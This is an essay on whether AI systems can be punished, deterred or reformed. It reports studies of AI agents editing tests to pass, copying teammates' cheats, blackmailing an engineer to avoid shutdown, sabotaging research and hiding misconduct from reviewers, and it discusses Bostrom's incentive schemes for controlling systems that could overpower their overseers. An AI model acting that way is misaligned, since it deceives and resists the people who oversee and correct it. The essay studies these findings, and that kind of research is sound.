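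Engineers can also edit the system by hand. They might add a filter to the surrounding code that rejects any change to a test file. They might also alter selected parameters in the model, which is hard because nobody knows what most of them do. Gabriel Hallevy, a legal scholar and perhaps the best-known defender of punishing AI, thinks rehabilitation and incapacitation both make sense for machines, but accounts of his view classify reprogramming differently. Reason's *Roombas in the Big House?* describes it as a way to rehabilitate a robot that has not learned for itself that an act is forbidden. Law and the Multiverse's *Age of Ultron, Part 2* lists it under incapacitation and counts only learning as rehabilitation.

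"Reprogramming" can be described as either restraint or reform because the word covers two kinds of change. A filter blocks an act but leaves the tendency behind it in place. An edit that removes the tendency is closer to reform, although it resembles surgery more than persuasion. With people the difference is usually clear, because we can lock up a burglar but can't directly remove his tendency to steal. With software, an engineer may not know whether she has removed a tendency or only blocked one way of acting on it.

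Of these measures, suspension looks most like prison. Abbott and Sarch describe how Swiss police in 2015 seized the Random Darknet Shopper, an art project in which a program received $100 in bitcoin each week to spend on an online marketplace. A gallery displayed the purchases, which included Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. Abbott and Sarch report that the authorities later returned the program and everything except the Ecstasy.

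Custody stopped the program from shopping. A human prisoner lives through his sentence, and may regret what he did or come to dread going back. A program has no such experience while it is switched off, and it restarts exactly as it stopped. Suspension therefore can't reform a program by itself, though it gives people time to find the fault. It could deter only a program that anticipates being switched off and has a goal it would otherwise be pursuing during that time.

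Deleting an AI system incapacitates it permanently if no copy survives, and rules out reform. Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey have called deletion the "robot death penalty". Abbott and Sarch think it could deter, but like Stahl's ban it would do so through its effect on people, here the developers, owners and users who would lose income from the system. Deletion is also a routine part of managing software. According to guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reproduced by myctrl.tools, an organisation may need to deactivate an AI system when the system reaches the end of its life, when its risks exceed what the organisation tolerates, or when the organisation lacks the means to fix it. None of these conditions requires the system to have broken a rule, and an engineer could use the same commands to retire an obsolete model as to respond to an offence.

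Deleting a system can express condemnation, depending on what people say when they do it. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, discusses Sparrow's case of an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Cogley thinks we could destroy or disable the aircraft "in a way that expresses condemnation" of what it did. An army could scrap the aircraft quietly, or after a public finding that it had committed a war crime. The effect on the aircraft would be the same, but the effect on the dead soldiers' families would probably differ.

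Hu (2019) goes further in *Robot Criminals* and argues that labelling a robot a criminal can by itself censure the wrong and ease the victims' distress, if the robot can make moral decisions, act on them and communicate its reasons. The label need not change anything in the robot. Condemnation can accompany any of the six measures or none, and its audience is mostly human.

### Two corrections from 2025

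On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began a return to the previous version that took about a day. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thought this had probably caused the flattery by weakening the main reward signal, which had kept it in check.

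The rollback was an odd sanction, if it was one at all, and seems better described as repairing a product than as reforming an offender. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version without improving it and restored an earlier one that had not caused the problem. The withdrawn version had also done more or less what its training rewarded, and OpenAI wrote about the episode as its own mistake.

That July, xAI disabled its chatbot Grok on the social network X after it posted antisemitic messages there. xAI later explained that an update to the code around the model had been live for 16 hours and had made Grok liable to echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. xAI removed that code and, by its own account, left the underlying model unchanged. This explanation is an excuse in Watson's sense, because it puts the fault outside the agent, like ice on a drone's camera. It is also convenient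 for the developer, since a model with firmer tendencies might not have echoed extremists even with that code in place.

Neither company tried to deter its model. To see what that would involve, it helps to state exactly when a threat works.

### When a threat deters

Deterrence has a simple condition. Let p be the chance that someone detects the offence and imposes the sanction, S the size of the sanction, and b what the offender gains by offending instead of complying. The threat deters if

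p × S > b.

If a ticket costs $3 and the fine for not having one is $60, a passenger should buy the ticket when inspectors catch more than one fare-dodger in twenty. This assumes that the passenger knows about the fine, has a fair idea of the odds, dislikes losing money and can act on the comparison. Real offenders often don't meet all these conditions. For instance, they may underestimate the chance of being caught.

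In the condition for deterrence, S only has to measure something that the offender acts to avoid, which need not be suffering. Hallevy, however, rejects deterrence for machines on the ground that they can't suffer. Law and the Multiverse replies that an AI that could not suffer might still try to preserve its own existence, though it would have to be very sophisticated. Jerry Kaplan, writing in Fortune (2015), does not require even self-preservation. He compares machines with companies, which courts can fine, exclude from markets, place under supervision or close down. He argues that one punishes a "synthetic intellect" by interfering with its ability to achieve its goals, and that a machine that pursues its goals rationally will change its behaviour in response.

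Kaplan's argument is sound for a machine that fits his description, like the agent that avoids a fine so that it can keep selling tickets. But the bug-fixing agent may have no goal beyond finishing its current task. If so, a threat to cancel the task might deter it, but a threat to suspend it next month would not.

Peter Asaro, whom Abbott and Sarch quote, raises a further difficulty for general deterrence. An agent can learn from another's punishment only if it recognises that its own possible choices resemble those that led to the punishment. Abbott and Sarch conceded in 2019 that AI systems were probably not responsive to punishment, though they thought responsive ones were possible in theory. They added that a developer who could make a system adapt to a conviction might do better to program it not to break the law in the first place. Asaro's requirement is less of an obstacle than it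 was, because a language model can at least read a description of another system's punishment and compare its own possible choices with the ones described. Whether the model then acts on the comparison is an empirical question.

### The same penalty in training

Training uses the same three quantities, but the machine needs no information about them. A simple model of the agent that edits its tests has a single parameter, θ. The probability that the agent takes the shortcut is the sigmoid of θ, σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^−θ), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. At θ = 0 the probability is 0.5.

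An edited test always passes, so the shortcut earns a reward of 1. An honest fix passes only some of the time and earns 0.6 on average. A reviewer detects the shortcut with probability p, and a detected shortcut loses 2. The shortcut is therefore worth 1 − 2p on average, and the agent's expected reward is

σ(θ) × (1 − 2p) + (1 − σ(θ)) × 0.6.

Training moves θ in the direction that raises this sum. The slope, or gradient, is

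σ(θ) × (1 − σ(θ)) × (0.4 − 2p).

The last factor is the difference in average reward between the shortcut and honest work. At θ = 0 the first two factors multiply to 0.25, so the expected gradient is a quarter of that difference. With a learning rate of 1, each training step adds the gradient to θ.

| Chance of detection | Average reward of shortcut | Gradient at the first step | Probability of shortcut after one step | After ten steps | What a calculating offender would do |
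|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.15 | 0.46 | 0.21 | Comply |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | +0.05 | 0.51 | 0.62 | Offend |

The break-even point of 0.2 is also the deterrence threshold. The shortcut yields 0.4 more than honest work (b = 1 − 0.6) and the sanction S is 2, so p × S exceeds b only when p is above 0.2. The thresholds match because the calculating offender's choice and the training algorithm's result both depend on which option yields more on average.

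A fare-dodger who faces too few inspectors goes on dodging fares as before, but an agent in training that faces too few reviewers takes shortcuts more and more often, because the rewards for the shortcuts they miss outweigh the penalties for those they catch. A developer who penalises cheating but seldom detects it may therefore be training the model to cheat.

Doubling the penalty to 4 would lower the threshold to 0.1. Legislators can raise penalties for people in the same way, but only up to a point. Abbott and Sarch note that it would be wrong to execute jaywalkers even if this saved lives, because nobody may suffer more than they deserve. They think AI systems have no interests or well-being, so this limit does not protect them. If they are right, the developer may set the penalty as high as she likes. She would still have a practical reason for restraint, because reviewers make mistakes,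 and a huge penalty for a false alarm could teach the agent to avoid legitimate fixes that look like cheating.

The example is much simpler than real training, where no single parameter stands for cheating and the algorithm estimates the gradient from a sample of attempts. But it shows that a "penalty" in training is a number in a calculation and works without anyone announcing it.

### Deterring an agent and altering it

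A deterred offender weighs a threat and remains the same agent. If the railway abolished its fines tomorrow, the passenger who had bought tickets only out of fear of inspectors would stop buying them. The agent in the first row of the table is different. Suppose the company stops training after ten steps, fires its reviewers and puts the agent to work. The agent will go on taking the shortcut about 21% of the time, and not 50%, though nothing now happens to it when it cheats. Training altered the agent and threatened it with nothing. (If training went on without the penalty, the agent would drift back toward the shortcut.)

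Retraining is therefore closer to rehabilitation than to deterrence, and closer to teaching an offender a trade than to making him see that he did wrong. Kaplan claims that obstructing a machine's goals both deters and rehabilitates it. But a machine that changes its behaviour only to get around an obstacle still has the same goals, so on his description the penalty deters it without reforming it.

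The contrast is less sharp for a machine that knows about its training. Bostrom argues that many kinds of agent would have reason to resist changes to their final goals, because after the change they would no longer pursue their present ones. Such an agent would have reason to treat retraining as a threat, and might behave well to avoid it.

An announced penalty can also come close to ordinary deterrence. Suppose the company writes in the agent's instructions that a reviewer checks one change in ten, and that the task will be cancelled if the agent is caught editing a test. The agent's parameters don't change, so in that respect it remains the same, like the passenger. But the warning also shows that the company objects to editing tests, and the agent might comply for that reason alone.

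The company could test whether the agent is responding to the threat by varying the text. It could forbid the edits without mentioning a penalty, then announce the same penalty with a detection rate of one in two, and then replace the penalty with one that has no bearing on the task. If the agent cheats less as the chance of detection rises, ignores irrelevant penalties and resumes cheating when the threat is removed, it is responding to the threat much as the passenger does. If any stern wording reduces cheating by the same amount, the threat is working as an instruction.

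The agent's reaction can still be a response to a threat even if it reacts only because it was trained on human writing, since people also learn from others which threats to take seriously. A stronger reason for doubt would be evidence that the agent had no goal the penalty could set back and was simply continuing the text as a frightened employee would.

Cogley's proposal lies between deterrence and plain retraining. He wants future military robots to have "machine guilt", a functional equivalent of guilt that need not involve feeling. Blame or punishment would cause the robot to represent that it had done wrong and how serious the wrong was, and these representations would make it revise its judgements about what it may do. The robot would change because it had registered that its act was wrong, whereas the agent in the example changes because an algorithm adjusts a number.

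He then asks why anyone should punish such a robot if its designers could make it revise itself as soon as someone told it that it had done wrong. He answers that the choice depends on how closely we want our practice to resemble human punishment, and that the robot can deserve punishment even if nobody needs to impose it. This concedes a lot, because if telling the robot is enough, disabling it adds nothing to its reform. The remaining reasons to disable it are to stop the robot in the meantime or to satisfy and reassure people.

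Telling a current language model that it did wrong usually changes its conduct for the rest of the conversation, and often gets an apology, but doesn't change its parameters. The next conversation starts without the correction unless someone stores it in the model's instructions or memory, or trains the model on it. Retraining can make the correction last, but it doesn't require the model to register that anything was wrong. Cogley's robot would register the wrong and be lastingly corrected at the same time, but he expected such robots to be a long way off.

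### When the machine is more capable than its overseers

Deterrence depends on the overseers' strength as well as the machine's responsiveness. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses "incentive methods", which give an AI system reasons to do what its makers want. Law and social pressure work this way on people and companies, but only where there is a balance of power. A fine would not deter a system that could overpower everyone else. In terms of the condition above, a system more capable than its overseers may be able to hide its offences, which lowers p, and to block or evade the sanction, which lowers S. It may also have more to gain, which raises b.

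Bostrom's most carefully worked-out scheme tries to settle all this in advance, as John Danaher explains in a 2014 summary for the IEET, a technology think tank. The makers create secret strings of numbers, called reward tokens, and build a system whose final goal is to receive them. They lock the tokens away and hand them out one at a time while the system cooperates. If it tries to seize the tokens, they destroy them. The first token gives the system 99% of all the satisfaction it could ever have, the second gives it 99% of what remains, and so on.

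Almost all the value still at stake at any moment therefore lies in the next token. Suppose the system has a risk below 1% of losing that token if it cooperates and at least 2% if it rebels. The extra percentage point of risk reduces its expected reward by about as much as all the later tokens together are worth, and it can expect to receive most of those anyway if it cooperates. So it should always cooperate. The scheme makes S very large and b very small, so a very small p is enough.

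Danaher reports three doubts that Bostrom himself raises:

- The system may not trust people to go on paying. They could change their minds, make mistakes or lose power, and it might take dangerous precautions against that.
- The people may be unable to tell whether what the system produces is good for them, in which case they will reward the wrong things.
- There are what Bostrom calls "esoteric considerations", such as the system's uncertainty about whether it is living in a computer simulation.

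The simulation worry is hard to assess, and Bostrom thinks such considerations might even make incentives work better. The other two problems also occur in human institutions, where employees distrust promises and managers reward the wrong things. They become more serious when the employee understands the work far better than the manager does.

Tigard concedes this limit for systems more intelligent than humans. He could answer that he meant sanctions in general, and that training, which needs no threat, might work where incentives fail. Training does avoid the problem of trust, since the system doesn't have to believe any promise. But somebody still has to detect the shortcut, and if reviewers catch only one in ten of a cleverer system's shortcuts, the bottom row of the table applies.

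## Whether retraining corrects more than the act it targets

Suppose reviewers catch the bug-fixing agent often enough that retraining stops it from editing tests. The company has got rid of one kind of act, but Tigard's argument needs more, because it relies on sanctions to improve the machine's conduct. A girl whose parents scold her for hitting her brother hasn't improved much if she starts hitting the neighbour's son instead, or if she behaves only while her parents are in the room.

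Reform therefore requires the agent to behave better in situations unlike the one that people corrected, and to keep doing so when circumstances change, such as after new instructions or further training. For example, the bug-fixing agent might also stop inventing figures in its progress reports, though nobody had penalised that, and still be honest about both a year later. Testers can check this only in situations left out of the training, because an agent trained for a test may pass it without having changed in any other way.

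### Training on the act and training on the reasons

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that AI models from several developers sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training Claude not to act this way, mostly using Claude Sonnet 4. Each of its three tests gave the model a goal and an unethical way to reach it: blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Before the extra training, the model acted unethically 22% of the time on average.

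To correct the offence, the researchers had Claude write thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. This helped surprisingly little. They then generated new answers under an instruction to think carefully about rules and honesty, and removed the instruction before training on them. The assistant resisted in both sets of transcripts, but in the new set it tended to explain why.

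In a further set of transcripts, users described their own dilemmas and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, facing no temptation itself. The table gives the amount of text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

| Training material | Tokens | Misconduct on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Assistant resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Assistant resists and gives ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
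| The same, with more transcripts | 85 million | 1% |
| Assistant advises a user on a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite | 3 million | 19% |

In the final rewrite, Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Leaving out this step removed most of the benefit, so the quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered more than the topic.

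The researchers also ran an automated audit for many other kinds of misconduct. Training on dilemmas like the tests did not reduce misconduct in the audit, and the model trained on advice did best. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. The company trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to get the newer training.

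Training the model on the offence itself therefore failed to reform it, while teaching it to reason about other people's dilemmas came much closer. This is awkward for a defender of sanctions, because a sanction responds to a particular offence and the training that worked best didn't mention the offence. A developer could still impose that training because of the offence, as a court may send a speeding driver on a road safety course. But the offence would then only have prompted a general moral education, which the developer would have had equally good reason to give a model that had never blackmailed anyone.

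There is also some evidence that such improvements last. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later training by reward, but that training also encouraged harmless behaviour. Training that rewarded misconduct would be a harder test, and the researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when cheating is rewarded.

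Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gave a more pessimistic view from the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models. It says that alignment training, meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results above, which show that broad improvement is possible, not that it is usual. In one of the experiments, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage a rival's cancer research when the scenario gave it a name other than Claude.

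### When narrow training spreads

Training sometimes changes far more than anyone intended. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to write code with hidden security flaws also began to give hostile or harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. It can also follow from reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure of success without doing the intended task, as the bug-fixing agent does when it edits the tests.

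Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained the language model Llama 3.3 on programming problems with incorrect tests, so that it could earn the reward by cheating. They then tested it in situations unrelated to programming. In one, it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system to monitor it. In another, it worked as a trading assistant and could invent a violation by a human colleague so that the firm would give it a larger role. Misconduct rose only in the runs where the model had learned to cheat.

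If that is typical, a developer who lets training reward small offences may be damaging the model's conduct in general, and correcting them early does more good than it appears to. But it may not be typical. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempted replication with 12 models in which only two consistently became broadly misaligned. The explanation is also disputed. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that narrow training wears away a model's earlier safety training. If so, the model would be losing an old correction rather than acquiring a bad character from the insecure code.

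### Whether it matters how people describe the act

There is now fairly good evidence that the words used in training matter, not just the numerical penalty, although most of that evidence concerns permission rather than condemnation. If only the penalty mattered, condemning a machine could affect only the people listening.

Jose and Stastny repeated their training with an added instruction that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but it scored about as well on the other tests as models that had never cheated. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, had found something similar with insecure code. They began every training example with the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" and removed the line afterwards. The model still wrote insecure code, but most of its wider misconduct disappeared. A line describing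 the code as subtly faulty also worked, but a similarly worded line with no mention of faults did not. Developers now use this technique, called inoculation prompting. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic's risk reports describe using it to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

One could read these results as showing that a model learns what sort of agent it is from the acts it is rewarded for. Rewarding it for breaking a rule makes it more inclined to break rules generally, but rewarding the same act when it is permitted does not. If so, calling an act wrong could change what a model learns from having done it.

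Tan and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation. If an instruction already makes the behaviour likely, training has less to change, so the model changes less overall. This would explain cases where nothing moral is at stake, such as when they trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, under the line "You always speak in Spanish". Without the line, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), reports that the more strongly an instruction brings out a bad behaviour before training, the less of that behaviour appears afterwards.

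The simpler explanation seems better supported. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* reports that statements resembling the training instruction can later trigger misconduct even when they mean the opposite, which would be surprising if the model had understood a moral judgement. Still, a line about malice can make insecure code more likely only if the model already associates the two. So what the model has absorbed about right and wrong from human writing affects what it learns, even if people's approval or disapproval does not.

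Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, came closer to testing disapproval. They trained four models on programming problems with a checking system that the models could fool. The instructions ranged from requesting such cheating to forbidding it. Forbidding it delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it. After training, one model could still recognise the tricks as cheating, yet, much as a person might, it described its own use of them as a way to *prevent* cheating. The training rewarded successful cheating even when the instructions forbade it, so there was little reason to expect the ban to hold.

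A defender of condemnation needs a different experiment, in which two models get the same penalty but only one is told what it did wrong. None of these researchers ran it. The nearest comparison is between transcripts in which Claude resisted temptation with reasons and those in which it resisted without them. The reasons made a large difference, but they were reasons for acting well, not blame for having acted badly.

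### Corrections that do not last

The protection from a change of wording can be fragile. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tested it on coding tasks under several system prompts, and the model still cheated between 23% and 45% of the time. Jose and Stastny mention a replication by other researchers that found no measurable benefit.

Even when a bad behaviour disappears, the model may still be capable of it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models that cheated nearly every time during training almost stopped once the researchers removed a line from the prompt, a change that left the models' parameters as they were. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that other prompts can bring such a behaviour back, especially if they put the model into an internal state like the one it was in during training. Many people who have given up smoking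 could also relapse, so perhaps reform should not require that a relapse be impossible, but it should at least survive an ordinary change of wording.

A model's statements about its values are also weak evidence that it has changed. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a harmless way of finding flaws. The model adopted this view and defended it in debate. If it had really absorbed the view, learning to cheat should not have corrupted it, just as it did not when the instructions permitted cheating. Instead, its misconduct scores after learning to cheat ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, higher than the 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents.

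Penalising the visible signs of misconduct can teach a model to conceal it. So a lower rate of detected offences does not establish reform unless the people checking can find the offences that the model hides.

### Whether penalising one agent deters others

A sanction that fails to reform the offender may still deter others if they learn of it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied cheating among AI agents that could see one another's work. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test, which a correct program would fail. The rules forbade writing code to fit the tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete. The cheating rate was 7% among agents working alone and 94% among those that saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat.

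Rejecting a cheat reduced later cheating but did not eliminate it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, and the next agent saw each cheat with the reviewer's verdict. Of those 172 agents, 59 still cheated. In another experiment, which is closer to a test of deterrence, the record of an accepted cheat ended with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheater "was penalized". Cheating fell from 96% to 68%, but some of that fall may be due to the reversal rather than the penalty, because the note included both.

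The most likely reason deterrence was so weak is that agents could also learn from the record how to cheat. Honest programs kept failing the faulty test, and the record included a cheating program that passed it.

Plain disapproval from a teammate sometimes worked better. When the record did not show whether the system had accepted the cheat, a message from an honest agent naming the faulty test and the rule cut the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 out of 84. When the record showed that the system had accepted it, 82% cheated despite a similar warning. *Law at the Speed of AI* left open whether disapproval from other agents changes what an agent does later. These results suggest that it can, at least within one task and before anyone in authority has approved the offence. However, they concern agents that witnessed a cheat, not the agent that committed it.

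The bad example's effect did not last long. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% for agents who had seen an empty record). But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. A correction made only in conversation fades in much the same way, and the effect of reading about a penalty probably would too.

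Deterrence was much stronger in other experiments. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had 12 language models choose a supplier for a company under an environmental regulation. Suppliers that met the standard cost nearly twice as much as those that didn't. Hearing that a peer company had been fined raised compliance from 8% to 92% in Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% in Gemini 3 Flash, but had little effect on the least compliant model. Breaking the rule only required choosing the cheaper supplier, so news of the fine gave the models new information only about enforcement, which may be why it worked so much better than in Vaid's experiments. Differences between the models also matter a great deal here. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where Vaid showed it an accepted cheat, while Hu and colleagues found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7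 copied a teammate's cheats up to 85% of the time.

Threats could also backfire. Gemini 3 Flash always complied when the rule was a plain command that mentioned no penalty. When Okamoto and colleagues added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell to 34%. The cheapest approved supplier cost exactly $2,400 more than the cheapest alternative, so any chance of escaping the audit made the expected penalty (p × S) smaller than the benefit of breaking the rule (b). With a likely audit and a fine of $7,200, the model always complied again. It had responded to the threats as a calculating offender would, which was worse than following the rule without being threatened, as it did at first. The researchers compare this with a well-known study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine for lateness.

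### Failed sanctions and responsible agents

These results weaken the forward-looking case for sanctioning machines. A developer can often stop a particular act, but has much less reason to expect that correcting it will improve the agent. Announcing a small penalty may make matters worse. This is a serious problem for Tigard, and a worse one for anyone who agrees with Schlick that being responsible just means being open to such influence.

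Whether a sanction works is a separate question from whether its target is responsible, so machines could be responsible even if retraining them fails. A burglar who reoffends after every sentence is still responsible for his burglaries, and most people would blame him more for the tenth than for the first. If Anthropic's advice training had worked perfectly, that would not have made Claude responsible for the blackmail either. A good trainer can produce lasting and general improvement in a dog without making the dog responsible for its behavior.

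The way a correction spreads may still be evidence about what the machine is like. In emergent misalignment, insecure code and hostile remarks increase together, though they have little in common except that both are bad. We would expect roughly this if the model had something like a character, so it gives some support to attributability. The support would be stronger if the character were harder to change. At present, a different name or a phrase that happens to resemble the training data can change how a model behaves, which makes its good and bad conduct look more like roles it has learned.

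## Whether a sanction that causes no suffering is punishment

Some philosophers would deny that retraining a machine punishes it, even if the retraining reformed it completely and permanently, because the machine felt nothing. Sparrow (2007) gave the best-known version of this objection in *Killer robots*, and concluded from it that a machine that cannot suffer also cannot be responsible for what it does.

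### Programmer, commander and machine

Sparrow's example is an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He supposes that it has made no targeting error and misunderstood no order. It knows what it is doing and has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that the bombing would frighten other enemy troops. A human pilot who did this would face a charge of war crimes. Sparrow looks for someone who could answer for the deaths the aircraft causes, because he thinks that an army can fight justly only if someone can answer for the deaths it causes. Otherwise, he thinks, it treats its enemies like vermin.

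The programmers would be at fault if they had been negligent. But if they had warned the army that the aircraft sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army took on the risk. More importantly, an aircraft that learns from experience may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow says blaming the programmers for these choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

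The commanding officer looks like a better candidate. We hold artillery officers responsible for shells that land off target, since they accepted that risk when they gave the order to fire. Sparrow thinks this is fair enough for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but not for one that really chooses its own targets. The officer's orders then influence what the weapon does without determining it, and the more autonomous it is, the less fair it becomes to blame the officer. (This is the step that Himmelreich rejects when he says that a commander still controls the risk.)

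The aircraft is the remaining candidate for responsibility. According to Sparrow, to hold someone responsible is to regard them as a fitting target of blame or praise, and therefore of punishment or reward. Someone can be responsible even if we cannot punish them in practice. A murderer who has died is still guilty, because punishment would have been appropriate. But Sparrow doubts that we can even imagine punishing a machine.

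Sparrow allows that a sophisticated machine could have states that work like desires, and that we could frustrate them. We could dock its wages, restrain it, send electric shocks through its damage sensors or destroy it. These measures might satisfy our wish for revenge, but he thinks they would be punishment only if they made the machine suffer, and in a way that moved us. A grieving relative who asked whether the aircraft had been punished enough would not be satisfied to hear that its gears lacked oil. Sparrow proposes a good test. Suppose we later find out that a different aircraft dropped the bomb. If we had punished this one, we would feel that we had done it a serious wrong and owed it compensation.

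A machine that passed the test would be a moral person, so the army would gain nothing by replacing human soldiers with such machines, because the machines' deaths would matter just as much.

### What the prisoner loses

In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2023) read Sparrow as relying on a retributive idea of punishment, and show how Danaher builds his "retribution gap" on the same argument. Sparrow's own position is a little broader, since he says in a note that deterrence also seems to require suffering, and that reform may or may not, depending on what it takes to motivate an offender to change. He is probably wrong about deterrence, because a threat can deter if it concerns anything the offender acts to avoid. If reform does not require suffering, his argument does not apply to reform, which is the aim that retraining serves best.

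Sparrow compares machines to child soldiers, who are autonomous enough that their commanders do not control them but not autonomous enough to be responsible. He expects machines to occupy the same position. Children can certainly suffer, but he exempts them because they cannot fully understand what they have done, and so cannot connect the punishment with the crime. By his own account, then, the capacity to suffer is not enough for punishment. Even if the aircraft were built to feel pain, it would not be punishable unless it also understood why it was being punished.

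Tigard replies to Sparrow that punishment can aim at results. He points out that we imprison offenders with psychopathy even though prison may not trouble them. If their indifference does not stop the sentence from being punishment, a machine's lack of feeling should not by itself rule out punishing the machine.

But the untroubled prisoner still loses something. He can't spend his money, go where he likes or swindle more people, and he wanted to do those things even if he stays calm about missing them. If he liked prison as much as his life outside, we might say that the sentence had protected the public without punishing him. Tigard's case therefore shows that someone can be punished without feeling distress, but not that he can be punished without losing anything he wants.

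If a company suspends its bug-fixing agent, the bug stays unfixed and the agent's goal is frustrated. But a chess program's goal is frustrated in the same way whenever it loses, and nobody thinks its opponents have harmed it. Someone who considers the suspension a punishment could answer that some losses are real even though nobody feels them. A woman whose friends slander her behind her back may be worse off even if she never finds out. But her loss depends on her caring what her friends think of her. The dispute is about whether an agent cares about fixing bugs in any sense that would make the delay bad for the agent and not just for its owner.

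Retraining is a stranger case because it changes the goal itself. If it succeeds, the agent no longer tends to edit the tests, so it has no frustrated wish to edit them. A gambler barred from a casino loses his evenings out, but one who loses the desire to gamble may be glad to be rid of it.

### Discipline without retribution

*Punishing Robots*, a reply to Sparrow, accepts that a machine without feelings cannot suffer retribution and asks which other functions of punishment would be missing. An army can incapacitate a robot by switching it off and rehabilitate it by retraining it. Deterrence is harder to replace, and for this the reply relies on frustrating the robot's goals. Its example is a robot ordered to clear a house of armed opponents. If the orders forbid killing any unarmed person, they prevent such killings, provided that the robot understands them and has no other aim. If they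 allow at most three such killings, they discourage them without ruling them out, because each one uses up part of the allowance.

In another version, killing any unarmed person means a 90% chance that a human reviewer declares the mission a failure. Let c be the robot's chance of clearing the house if it is willing to kill unarmed people, and h its chance if it is not. The first course leads to a successful mission with probability 0.1 × c, so the robot should hold back as long as

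h > 0.1 × c.

If killing would guarantee that the robot clears the house, it will kill only if its chance of clearing the house without killing is below 10%. If killing would give it only a 60% chance, the threshold falls to 6%.

This is a form of deterrence that requires no feeling. A footnote describes how it could go wrong when a robot with an allowance of three deaths has cleared three rooms of a house without hurting anyone. With only one room left, the robot has no reason to save the allowance, so it may throw in grenades. The reply concludes that people should supervise the robot and update its orders as it goes. A soldier who holds fire only for fear of a court martial may make the same kind of calculation, so the case doesn't show that the robot is undeterred. But an allowance of deaths looks more like a budget than a punishment, and when the robot stays within it, nobody has held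 it to account for anything.

*Punishing Robots* questions whether retribution has much value by itself and notes that states often give it up for peace, as the Allies did when they granted Emperor Hirohito immunity. That is a reasonable argument against banning a weapon that saves lives merely because nobody can take revenge on it, but it is weaker support for the claim that we can punish machines. An amnesty makes sense only for someone it would otherwise be fitting to punish, so it would make no sense for a landmine.

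### Guilt without pain

Cogley tries to meet Sparrow's challenge more directly, by describing a robot that would deserve blame without being able to suffer. He begins with what he calls the Design Argument:

1. A robot that works among people cannot rely on fixed rules, because people are inventive and hard to predict. (Even self-service checkouts need a human attendant for the unusual cases.)
2. It must therefore learn from new information.
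3. In unfamiliar situations, people learn how to behave partly from moral criticism and the threat of rejection.
4. A robot that is to do well among people must therefore be able to interpret blame and respond to it.

The robot will sometimes make mistakes, so it also needs an internal state that prompts it to correct them. In Cogley's account, machine guilt is that state.

The step from people to robots is doubtful. People learn from blame, but a robot might learn the same lesson from another kind of feedback. Cogley himself suggests training a military robot by having people score battlefield recordings as morally better or worse, with a neural network adjusting to the scores. He adapts this from a proposal for self-driving cars that uses recordings of crashes and near misses. Nobody in this procedure blames the network, and it could presumably learn to spare surrendering soldiers without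 representing itself as guilty. The Design Argument therefore gives engineers a good reason to build robots that learn from correction, but a weaker reason to build robots that recognise blame.

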